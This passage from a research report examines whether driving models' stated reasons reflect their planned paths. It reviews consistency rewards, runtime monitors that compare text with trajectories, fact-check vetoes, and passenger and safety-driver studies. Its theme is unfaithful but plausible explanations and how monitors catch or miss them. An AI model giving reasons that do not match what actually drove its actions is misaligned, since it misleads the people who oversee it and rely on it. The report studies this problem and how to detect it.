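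Swapping records would also be a useful control for *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*. If a VLA trained on reasons from the wrong scenes improved nearly as much, the gain would have little to do with their content. Writing a longer answer gives a model more computation before it chooses a path, and this alone might account for part of the improvement.

### Rewarding text that agrees with the path

Foutter and colleagues try to improve the text with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They first compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 scenes before and after this kind of training. The training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

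Their own model writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a decision z₃, such as "yield, keep lane", before its trajectory a. In a fully faithful model, each piece would depend only on the one before it:

images → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Nobody can confirm this chain just by reading the outputs, so the researchers reward something they can check, which is whether the pieces agree. They trained a critic network, Pinocchio, to judge five pairs. Four are the neighbours in the chain, and the fifth is the justification and the trajectory. If P_e is the critic's estimate of the probability that pair e is consistent, the reward is

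r = −ADE + Σ_e log P_e + r_format

ADE is the average distance from the human driver's path, and r_format penalizes output in the wrong layout. Because of the logarithm, a single contradiction lowers the sum sharply. Five pairs at 0.9 add up to −0.53, while four pairs at 0.95 and one at 0.05 add up to −3.2.

For comparison, Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward for text that raises the model's confidence in its own trajectory, â:

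r_reason = tanh(10 × [log p(â | o, z) − log p(â | o)])

Here o is what the car observes and z is the whole reasoning text. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the model gives its path a probability of 0.20 without the text and 0.25 with it, the reward is 0.98, close to the maximum.

Both rewards test a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues prove that if the model produces its trajectory through the text, a perfect judge will find that all five pairs agree. But the pairs can also agree when the images affect the trajectory directly.

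The confidence reward has a similar gap. Text should make a path more likely if the path depends on it, but text that only announces the path also makes it more likely. Suppose a model is about to slow down because its ego history shows the car slowing, and it writes "slow down for the pedestrian". The words "slow down" make a slower path more likely, so the text earns the reward even if the pedestrian had no influence on the plan.

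The researchers trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each pair was consistent.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | All pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Confidence in its own path | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Own text against swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
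| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training with the confidence reward made the text slightly less consistent. Pinocchio produced the most consistent text, with slightly lower accuracy, but its lead over the reward for matching reference reasoning was only four points. Gemini had also labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, so part of that lead may come from learning to produce text that Gemini rates as consistent. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched the majority judgment of human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

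The swapped-text reward comes closest to an intervention. It compares the model's confidence in its path given its own text with its confidence given text that calls for a different manoeuvre, so a model that ignores the text earns no reward. The resulting text was hardly more consistent with the path than under the reward for path accuracy (43.9% against 43.4%). The swapped-text reward may still have made the path depend more on the text without Gemini detecting it, because Gemini saw only the finished text and path. Foutter and colleagues did not test this by editing the text of their trained models. In contrast, the losses that Rountree and colleagues used for concept layers act directly on how the output responds when a concept changes.

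In a final test, the researchers added hazards such as a fire or a fallen cyclist to the images of 66 German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's text and path both responded sensibly to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only five scenes versus three. Because the test changed the images and not the text, the text and the path could have responded to the hazard separately.

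### Checking the stated manoeuvre while the car drives

Yu and colleagues leave the driving model unchanged and add a monitor that compares the model's text with its trajectory. Their simplest monitor matches both to a fixed list of manoeuvres and checks whether they agree. A more flexible one uses another AI model to rate the consistency from 1 to 5, given the text and the path's coordinates. The best version also gives that second model the path's position within its lane, using a detailed map.

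Knowing the car's position in its lane can reverse a judgement about whether its path matches the stated reason. In one scene, on a road that curved right, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car was pointing, so a judge given only the coordinates flagged a mismatch. But measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the text.

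Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 Alpamayo reasons that their annotators had accepted, including the 26 that did not match the path.

| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not reported |
| Lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not reported |
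| Lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane position, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The best monitor caught 81% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 5% of the consistent plans. But the model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and of the timed monitors that use lane position, only the one with Jev 1.14 as judge came close to keeping up. That monitor wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent plans. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, though, because each plan covers several seconds and overlaps with the next.

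Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more mismatches. With the small judge Qwen3.5-4B, this rule raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

These figures also depend on people having removed the unreliable reasons before the test. A monitor in a car would have to remove them itself, and Yu and colleagues have not yet built that part.

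Mismatches seem to be a useful warning of danger. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones, and the best monitor flagged all seven. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, it typically flagged only seven.

Consistency is still much weaker than causation. The monitor checks whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, not whether the stated reason led to it. "Slow down for the red light" passes if the car slows, even if the planner was only continuing the car's recent motion. A narrator given the finished path to describe would pass nearly every time without influencing the car, and ORION came close to this in the Uber tests.

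The check is more informative when it raises an alarm than when it passes. If the text calls for a stop but the planned path speeds up, the text cannot be a correct account of that plan.

### Facts that can veto a path

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, separate the reasoning from the planner altogether. Their planner, Drive-JEPA, stays frozen. It proposes 32 paths from the front camera and gives each a score s_k. A separate vision-language model fills in a fact sheet about the scene, with entries such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the length of free road ahead. A short program, the fact check, then removes every path that contradicts the sheet:

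S(F) = {k : path k breaks no rule, given the facts F}

chosen path = the path in S(F) with the highest s_k

Five rules require a path to stay within the free width of the road, keep clear of other road users, avoid oncoming lanes, stop before a red light's stop line and go no more than 3 metres beyond the free distance. If every path breaks a rule, the planner's original choice stands.

Suppose the planner scores "continue" at 0.9 and "stop" at 0.7, and the sheet lists a red light. The program removes "continue" and the car stops. Changing that entry to "green" makes the car continue. Anyone can trace the change to that entry and check the entry against the map or the video.

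On navhard, a set of difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the fact check changed the path in 1,221 of 5,912 frames and raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. The score was 3.5 points lower with facts from a different scene than with facts from the correct one, so the sheet's contents affect how well the car drives.

A stricter control gave a less certain result. In the same frames where the fact check stepped in, the researchers switched to the planner's next-best path without using any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2), so much of the gain may have come from abandoning a poor first choice, whatever the stated reason. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the lead over the equivalent control was 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6), so accurate facts probably help.

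The vision-language model often stated facts that were wrong. It missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the changes. An auditor could see exactly why the fact check had intervened and still find that the reason was false.

Jain and colleagues also fed the facts into two learned components. The first, which re-ranked the planner's paths, used the facts: removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, and its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. The second, a retrained version of the planner's output stage, scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without them. Both differences could be due to chance. The facts changed the driving in both cases without clear benefit, and nobody could tell which fact had caused a particular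 change.

The facts added little once the rest of the system had improved. A new path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, neither of which uses the facts, raised the navhard score to 51.8. Using the stated free distance to limit how far the car could travel then added 0.3 points. On navtest, a larger set of mostly easier scenes, the same limit lowered the score by 2.0 points.

The losses came from scenes where the original planner already drove well and the limit made the car stop too early. In the 344 navtest scenes where that planner failed, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points, but distances taken from unrelated scenes did about as well. The benefit probably came from stopping earlier, whether or not the stated distance was right.

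The method explains why the fact check rejected a path, but not why the planner chose that path or which features led it to choose the replacement. In about four-fifths of the navhard frames, the fact check changed nothing, so the driving decision was as opaque as before. A hazard missing from the sheet cannot change the path.

### If the stated reason were false, would the car drive differently?

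Of the four proposals, only the fact check has been shown to tie the stated reason to the plan, and whether it does depends on the error. Suppose the sheet reports a red light on a road that has none. If the planner's preferred path crosses the supposed stop line and another path stops before it, the car will stop. An ordinary program enforces the false statement, so the planner does not have to understand it. But if the sheet leaves out a real red light, the fact check does nothing and the planner drives as it would have without the check.

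With Yu and colleagues' monitor, a false reason would not by itself change the path. If the stated reason were "stop for the red light" but the path continued, the monitor would probably raise an alarm, and a car could be programmed to brake or plan again in response. The researchers tested the monitor only on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether this would make driving safer. The monitor would most likely miss a false reason that fits the manoeuvre, such as keeping distance from the car ahead when the car was actually slowing for a red light.

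It is unknown whether the Pinocchio-trained model's path would follow its text if someone changed the text. Its reward favours text and paths that agree, but training never tests this case. The swapped-text reward tests something similar, so a model trained with it may be more likely to respond to a false reason, even though its text scored much worse for consistency.

The answer is also unknown for *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, although its text is detailed enough to determine most of the car's movement along the road. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path almost unchanged, but those reasons, unlike the ones in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, did not specify a speed for every half second. A much more demanding test would be to insert a complete red-light calculation into the model's text when the road is clear. If the car still drove on, its detailed reasons would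 be a poor guide to its plan, even if they accurately imitated the log of a planner that did stop for red lights.

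## What explanations do for the people in the car

The people in the car do not always need a driving model's stated reason to reflect its plan, though researchers have put much effort into connecting the two. Almost any description that matches the road can reassure a passenger who wants reassurance. But a safety driver deciding whether to grab the wheel needs to know what the system has missed, and an explanation that merely fits the scene can hide that.

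User studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like and trust the car, whether they can predict what it will do next, and whether they take over in time. An explanation can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

### Trust and liking

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the simulated car braked by itself for obstacles. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

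Students who heard the reason accepted the car more readily, giving it 24.3 points on an index of four ten-point ratings such as "helpful" and "reliable", compared with 21.4 from those who did not. Those who heard both messages drove over the edge of the road least often, an average of 1.06 times, compared with 2.81 for those who heard only "Car is braking". But they also felt the most anxious and annoyed. The safety evidence is modest because the groups were small and only one of six driving measures differed significantly.

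In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations on real roads by showing passengers graphics overlaid on the view from the car. (This Kim is not the Berkeley researcher.) According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that took part, the study compared seven display conditions. One display marked objects such as buses and pedestrians, another showed a heat map of hazardous areas, and a third combined them. The displays appeared either all the time or only in risky moments. Marking the objects improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions.

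Kenny and colleagues list the study among those in which a human driver played the part of the automated car, so there was no driving network for the display to represent faithfully. The heat map came from a separate network trained on crash data. Passengers still trusted the car more, so a plausible explanation is enough to reassure people.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of explanations and drivers' trust, notes that explanations from automated vehicles have not consistently raised trust or made people prefer the vehicle.

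More commentary does not necessarily help either. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) gave 41 people simulated rides in a virtual-reality headset. On some rides, a voice commented on every event. On others, it spoke immediately about an approaching emergency vehicle, delayed two less urgent messages by 20 seconds, and left three events unmentioned, including a pedestrian crossing in plain view. Trust was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96 out of 7. People found the selective voice much less intrusive (2.14 compared with 3.71) but also less useful (3.71 compared with 4.51).

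Some participants treated speech as proof that the car had detected something. One said that hearing a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another felt that silence took away useful evidence. But the researchers had recorded every message in advance, and a script played them. A passenger in a real car could make the same mistake if the narrator processes its view of the road separately from the planner, because the narrator may detect an ambulance that the planner has missed.

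### Explanations that people can see are wrong

In the largest of these experiments, *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave people false explanations. They showed 232 participants short simulated videos of a car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each participant saw nine scenarios in three versions. The car drove correctly in all three, and only the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and the third also described the car as merging right.

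| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

When the car misstated its action, satisfaction and confidence were both nearly half a point lower if the announced action would have caused a crash than if it would have been harmless.

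Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that viewers lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. Whether that reaction was reasonable depends on what produced the explanation. If the driving system produced it, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is a sign of a perception fault, and trusting the car less makes sense. If a separate network produced it, the viewers lost confidence in good driving because of that other network's mistake. Nobody in the study could tell which kind of explanation they were getting, and a passenger usually can't either.

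*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) examined the opposite temptation, to hide mistakes behind vague wording. Its 39 participants each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the explanations used "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a lorry and "traffic sign" for every traffic light, which would have concealed any misidentification. The other two rides had specific explanations, with one error in 22 on one ride and 12 errors in 24 on the other. None of the errors affected how the car drove.

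Perceived safety averaged 4.89 out of 7 on the vague ride, 4.93 on the ride with detailed explanations and one error, and 3.86 on the ride with 12 errors. Anxiety was about the same on the first two rides (2.81 and 2.79) and higher on the third (3.93). According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but its results show no significant difference in perceived safety between the vague ride and either of the others.

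A company that wants relaxed passengers therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague. Vagueness may be harmless when the system mislabels a car as a van, but it would also hide a serious perception fault from someone whose job is to catch it.

In both experiments, people could see that the explanation was wrong by comparing it with the road. They can't detect an unfaithful explanation this way if it fits the scene. If a planner brakes because of its ego history and the display shows "pedestrian crossing" while a pedestrian is crossing, viewers will mark the explanation as accurate. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research on other AI systems in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where people who saw only one kind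 of explanation rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were unfaithful or genuine. Neither finding comes from driving, but there is little reason to expect passengers to do better. Trust ratings are therefore nearly useless for finding unfaithful explanations unless those explanations also contradict the scene.

### Predicting the car's next move

Most of these experiments measured how aware or confident people felt, and few tested whether they could actually predict what the car would do. The 2024 CW-Net study measured only how much people agreed with a driver's mistaken idea of the car, though the later CW-Net studies in *Nature* did test predictions.

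An occupant mainly needs the planned path to predict what the car will do in the next few seconds. A display can draw this path directly from the planner's output, without anyone interpreting a hidden unit. The drawing accurately shows the plan but not the reason for it. If the path shows the car stopping as a pedestrian crosses, the occupant knows that it will stop but not whether it will set off again once the pedestrian has crossed. The car may stay there if the planner is stopping for a vehicle that does not exist.

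A plausible reason often fills that gap well enough. A planner trained on human driving usually stops for red lights, so a passenger who reads "red light" can usually expect the car to wait for green. That prediction fails in scenes where the planner has learned something other than the human rule. The toy planner at the start of this report barely braked for a car stopping in front of it, although its narrator always gave that as the reason for braking. People need to know what the car actually responds to in order to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

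False statements about actions are also easier to catch than false reasons. If a voice announces a merge and the car stays in its lane, everyone on board knows within seconds. But passengers may see nothing during the drive to show that the voice gave the wrong reason for a stop. They can ride for months with a mistaken idea of how the car works because nothing they have been able to check contradicts it.

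University of Michigan researchers found that explanations build trust only when they come before the car acts. DBusiness quotes one of them, Lionel Robert, as saying that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". By that standard, a network that explains a manoeuvre by observing the car perform it will always be too late. To explain the manoeuvre in advance, the network must either receive the car's plan or predict it.

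### Taking over in time

A safety driver's job is hardest when the system fails without sounding an alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *From Awareness to Intent*. They tested 48 experienced drivers in a motion simulator on six silent failures each, including one in which a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. The drivers supervised an automated system that would hit the hazard unless they braked or steered.

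One group had no added display. A second saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the system had detected. A third saw the planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. When the system failed, the displays showed the failure accurately. The box around the pedestrian was missing, or the green line ran straight through where the pedestrian was about to be.

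The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.61 points over no display, on a scale where the average score was 5.2. The planned path had a larger effect on trust, raising it by 15.5 points when shown alone and by 20.8 when shown with the boxes, on a scale where drivers' scores ran from 0 to 91. All of these drivers were supervising a system that failed six times, so greater trust may not be what a safety driver needs.

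Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but the researchers did find an indirect link, in which the displays raised awareness and more aware drivers took over more often. However, the drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just avoided a crash may well remember having been alert, so part of the link could come from the effect of taking over on the ratings.

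The displays could help only because they accurately showed what the system had detected and planned. If an engineer replaced them with a separate network that found pedestrians in the camera image and drew a box around each one, the picture would match the road better. But it would also show a box around a pedestrian the driving system had missed, and the driver would lose the only clue to the failure.

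The danger grows as the driver gets used to the display. Imagine a planner that misses one pedestrian in 50, paired with a narrator that notices all of them. "Slowing for pedestrian" appears 50 times, and 49 times the car slows. On the fiftieth, the car is travelling at 13 metres per second (about 29 mph) with the pedestrian 39 metres ahead. Braking firmly, at 6.5 metres per second squared, it needs

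13² / (2 × 6.5) = 13 metres

to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or two seconds, before the driver must have the brakes on. A driver with no display might start to worry as soon as the car fails to slow. A driver who has just read that it is slowing has a reason to wait, and one second of waiting uses up half the time available.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none because it is most reassuring when the explanation network detects a hazard that the planner misses. In the CW-Net cyclist test, by contrast, seeing that a concept was inactive made the safety driver more cautious, even though the car kept stopping.

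No group in the simulator study saw boxes around hazards that the system had missed, so the size of this harm is unknown. Researchers could easily add such a group and count the takeovers.

### How much an occupant can read in a few seconds

Atakishiyev and colleagues divide a takeover into two steps: the driver responds to the car's request, then performs the manoeuvre by hand. Together these usually take a few seconds. In a silent failure, the car makes no request, so the driver also has to find the problem. In the simulator, the hazards or the clues to them were visible for 8 to 15 seconds, yet drivers took control with an average of only 1.1 seconds to spare.

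These intervals leave little time for a sentence. People read roughly four words a second and listen to about two and a half. In the Berkeley data set, the description of an action and its reason averages 13.8 words, which would take about 3.5 seconds to read or 5.5 seconds to hear. At 13 metres per second, the car covers 45 metres while a passenger reads the description and 72 metres while a passenger listens to it.

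Even the short messages in the Stanford experiment barely fit in the time available. "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second to speak, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three, so the car would have been braking well before the sentence ended. Koo and colleagues think the combined message annoyed drivers because they had to process two pieces of information at once. Being told about braking that had already started may also have annoyed them.

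Drivers tend to ask for more information than they can use. Manhua Wang's dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information but may have reacted to hazards more slowly when they received it. In the silent-failure experiment, drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness than those who also saw the planned path.

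Showing explanations only when the risk is high can reduce the load. Kim, Yeo and colleagues found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show them, particularly for passengers who felt overwhelmed. For a safety driver, this works only if the estimate does not depend on the perception that has failed. A system that has missed a pedestrian may also calculate that the road is safe, leaving the display blank when the driver most needs it.

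Passengers in a car that needs no driver have far more time. When Hamid and colleagues delayed a message about a blocked drop-off point by 20 seconds, people rated the timing as more appropriate (5.00 out of 7, versus 4.05 for an immediate message), and the message was not significantly less useful. A full sentence of reasoning can suit a passenger wondering why the ride has stopped or an engineer reviewing the recording, but a missing box or a two-word warning serves a safety driver better.

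### What the assistants in Waymo and Tesla cars can report

The Gemini assistant that Waymo began adding to its Ojai robotaxis in July 2026 has no access to real-time driving data, so it does not read the planner or the perception system. It also cannot control the car's movement or routing, according to *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026). InsideEVs' *Entra, parla, rilassati* reports that the assistant still explains the route, gives updates on detours and answers questions about how the robotaxi works. If a passenger asks why the car has just braked, it can either guess or decline to answer.

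The Ojai also has three screens that show trip information and media, and a Calm Mode that limits them to essential trip details. Digital Trends' *Waymo wants your next robotaxi ride to feel less like a taxi* describes these functions but does not specify whether any of the information comes from the planner.

Tesla has put the Grok chatbot in its cars. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Grok Playbook Meets Its Match?*, Grok handles climate control, phone calls and questions about the vehicle, and is separate from the Full Self-Driving software. It may or may not still be able to read driving data. These accounts of the two assistants also don't establish what information the cars' own driving displays use.

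There are good reasons to keep a chatbot away from the controls, and InsideEVs presents Waymo's separation of the two as a safeguard against passengers' requests affecting the braking or steering. But to give an explanation, the assistant only needs to read driving data. A one-way feed could supply the colour of the traffic light as the perception system registered it, the planned path, and whether a backup system had taken over. The assistant could then answer "Did the car see that cyclist?" from a record. It would still have to guess why the planner chose its path, and a fluent chatbot might present the guess as confidently as the record.

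In a robotaxi, a wrong explanation would mostly mislead a curious passenger, because nobody on board has to take over. In a car that its owner must supervise, the same explanation could affect how closely the owner watches the road on the next drive.
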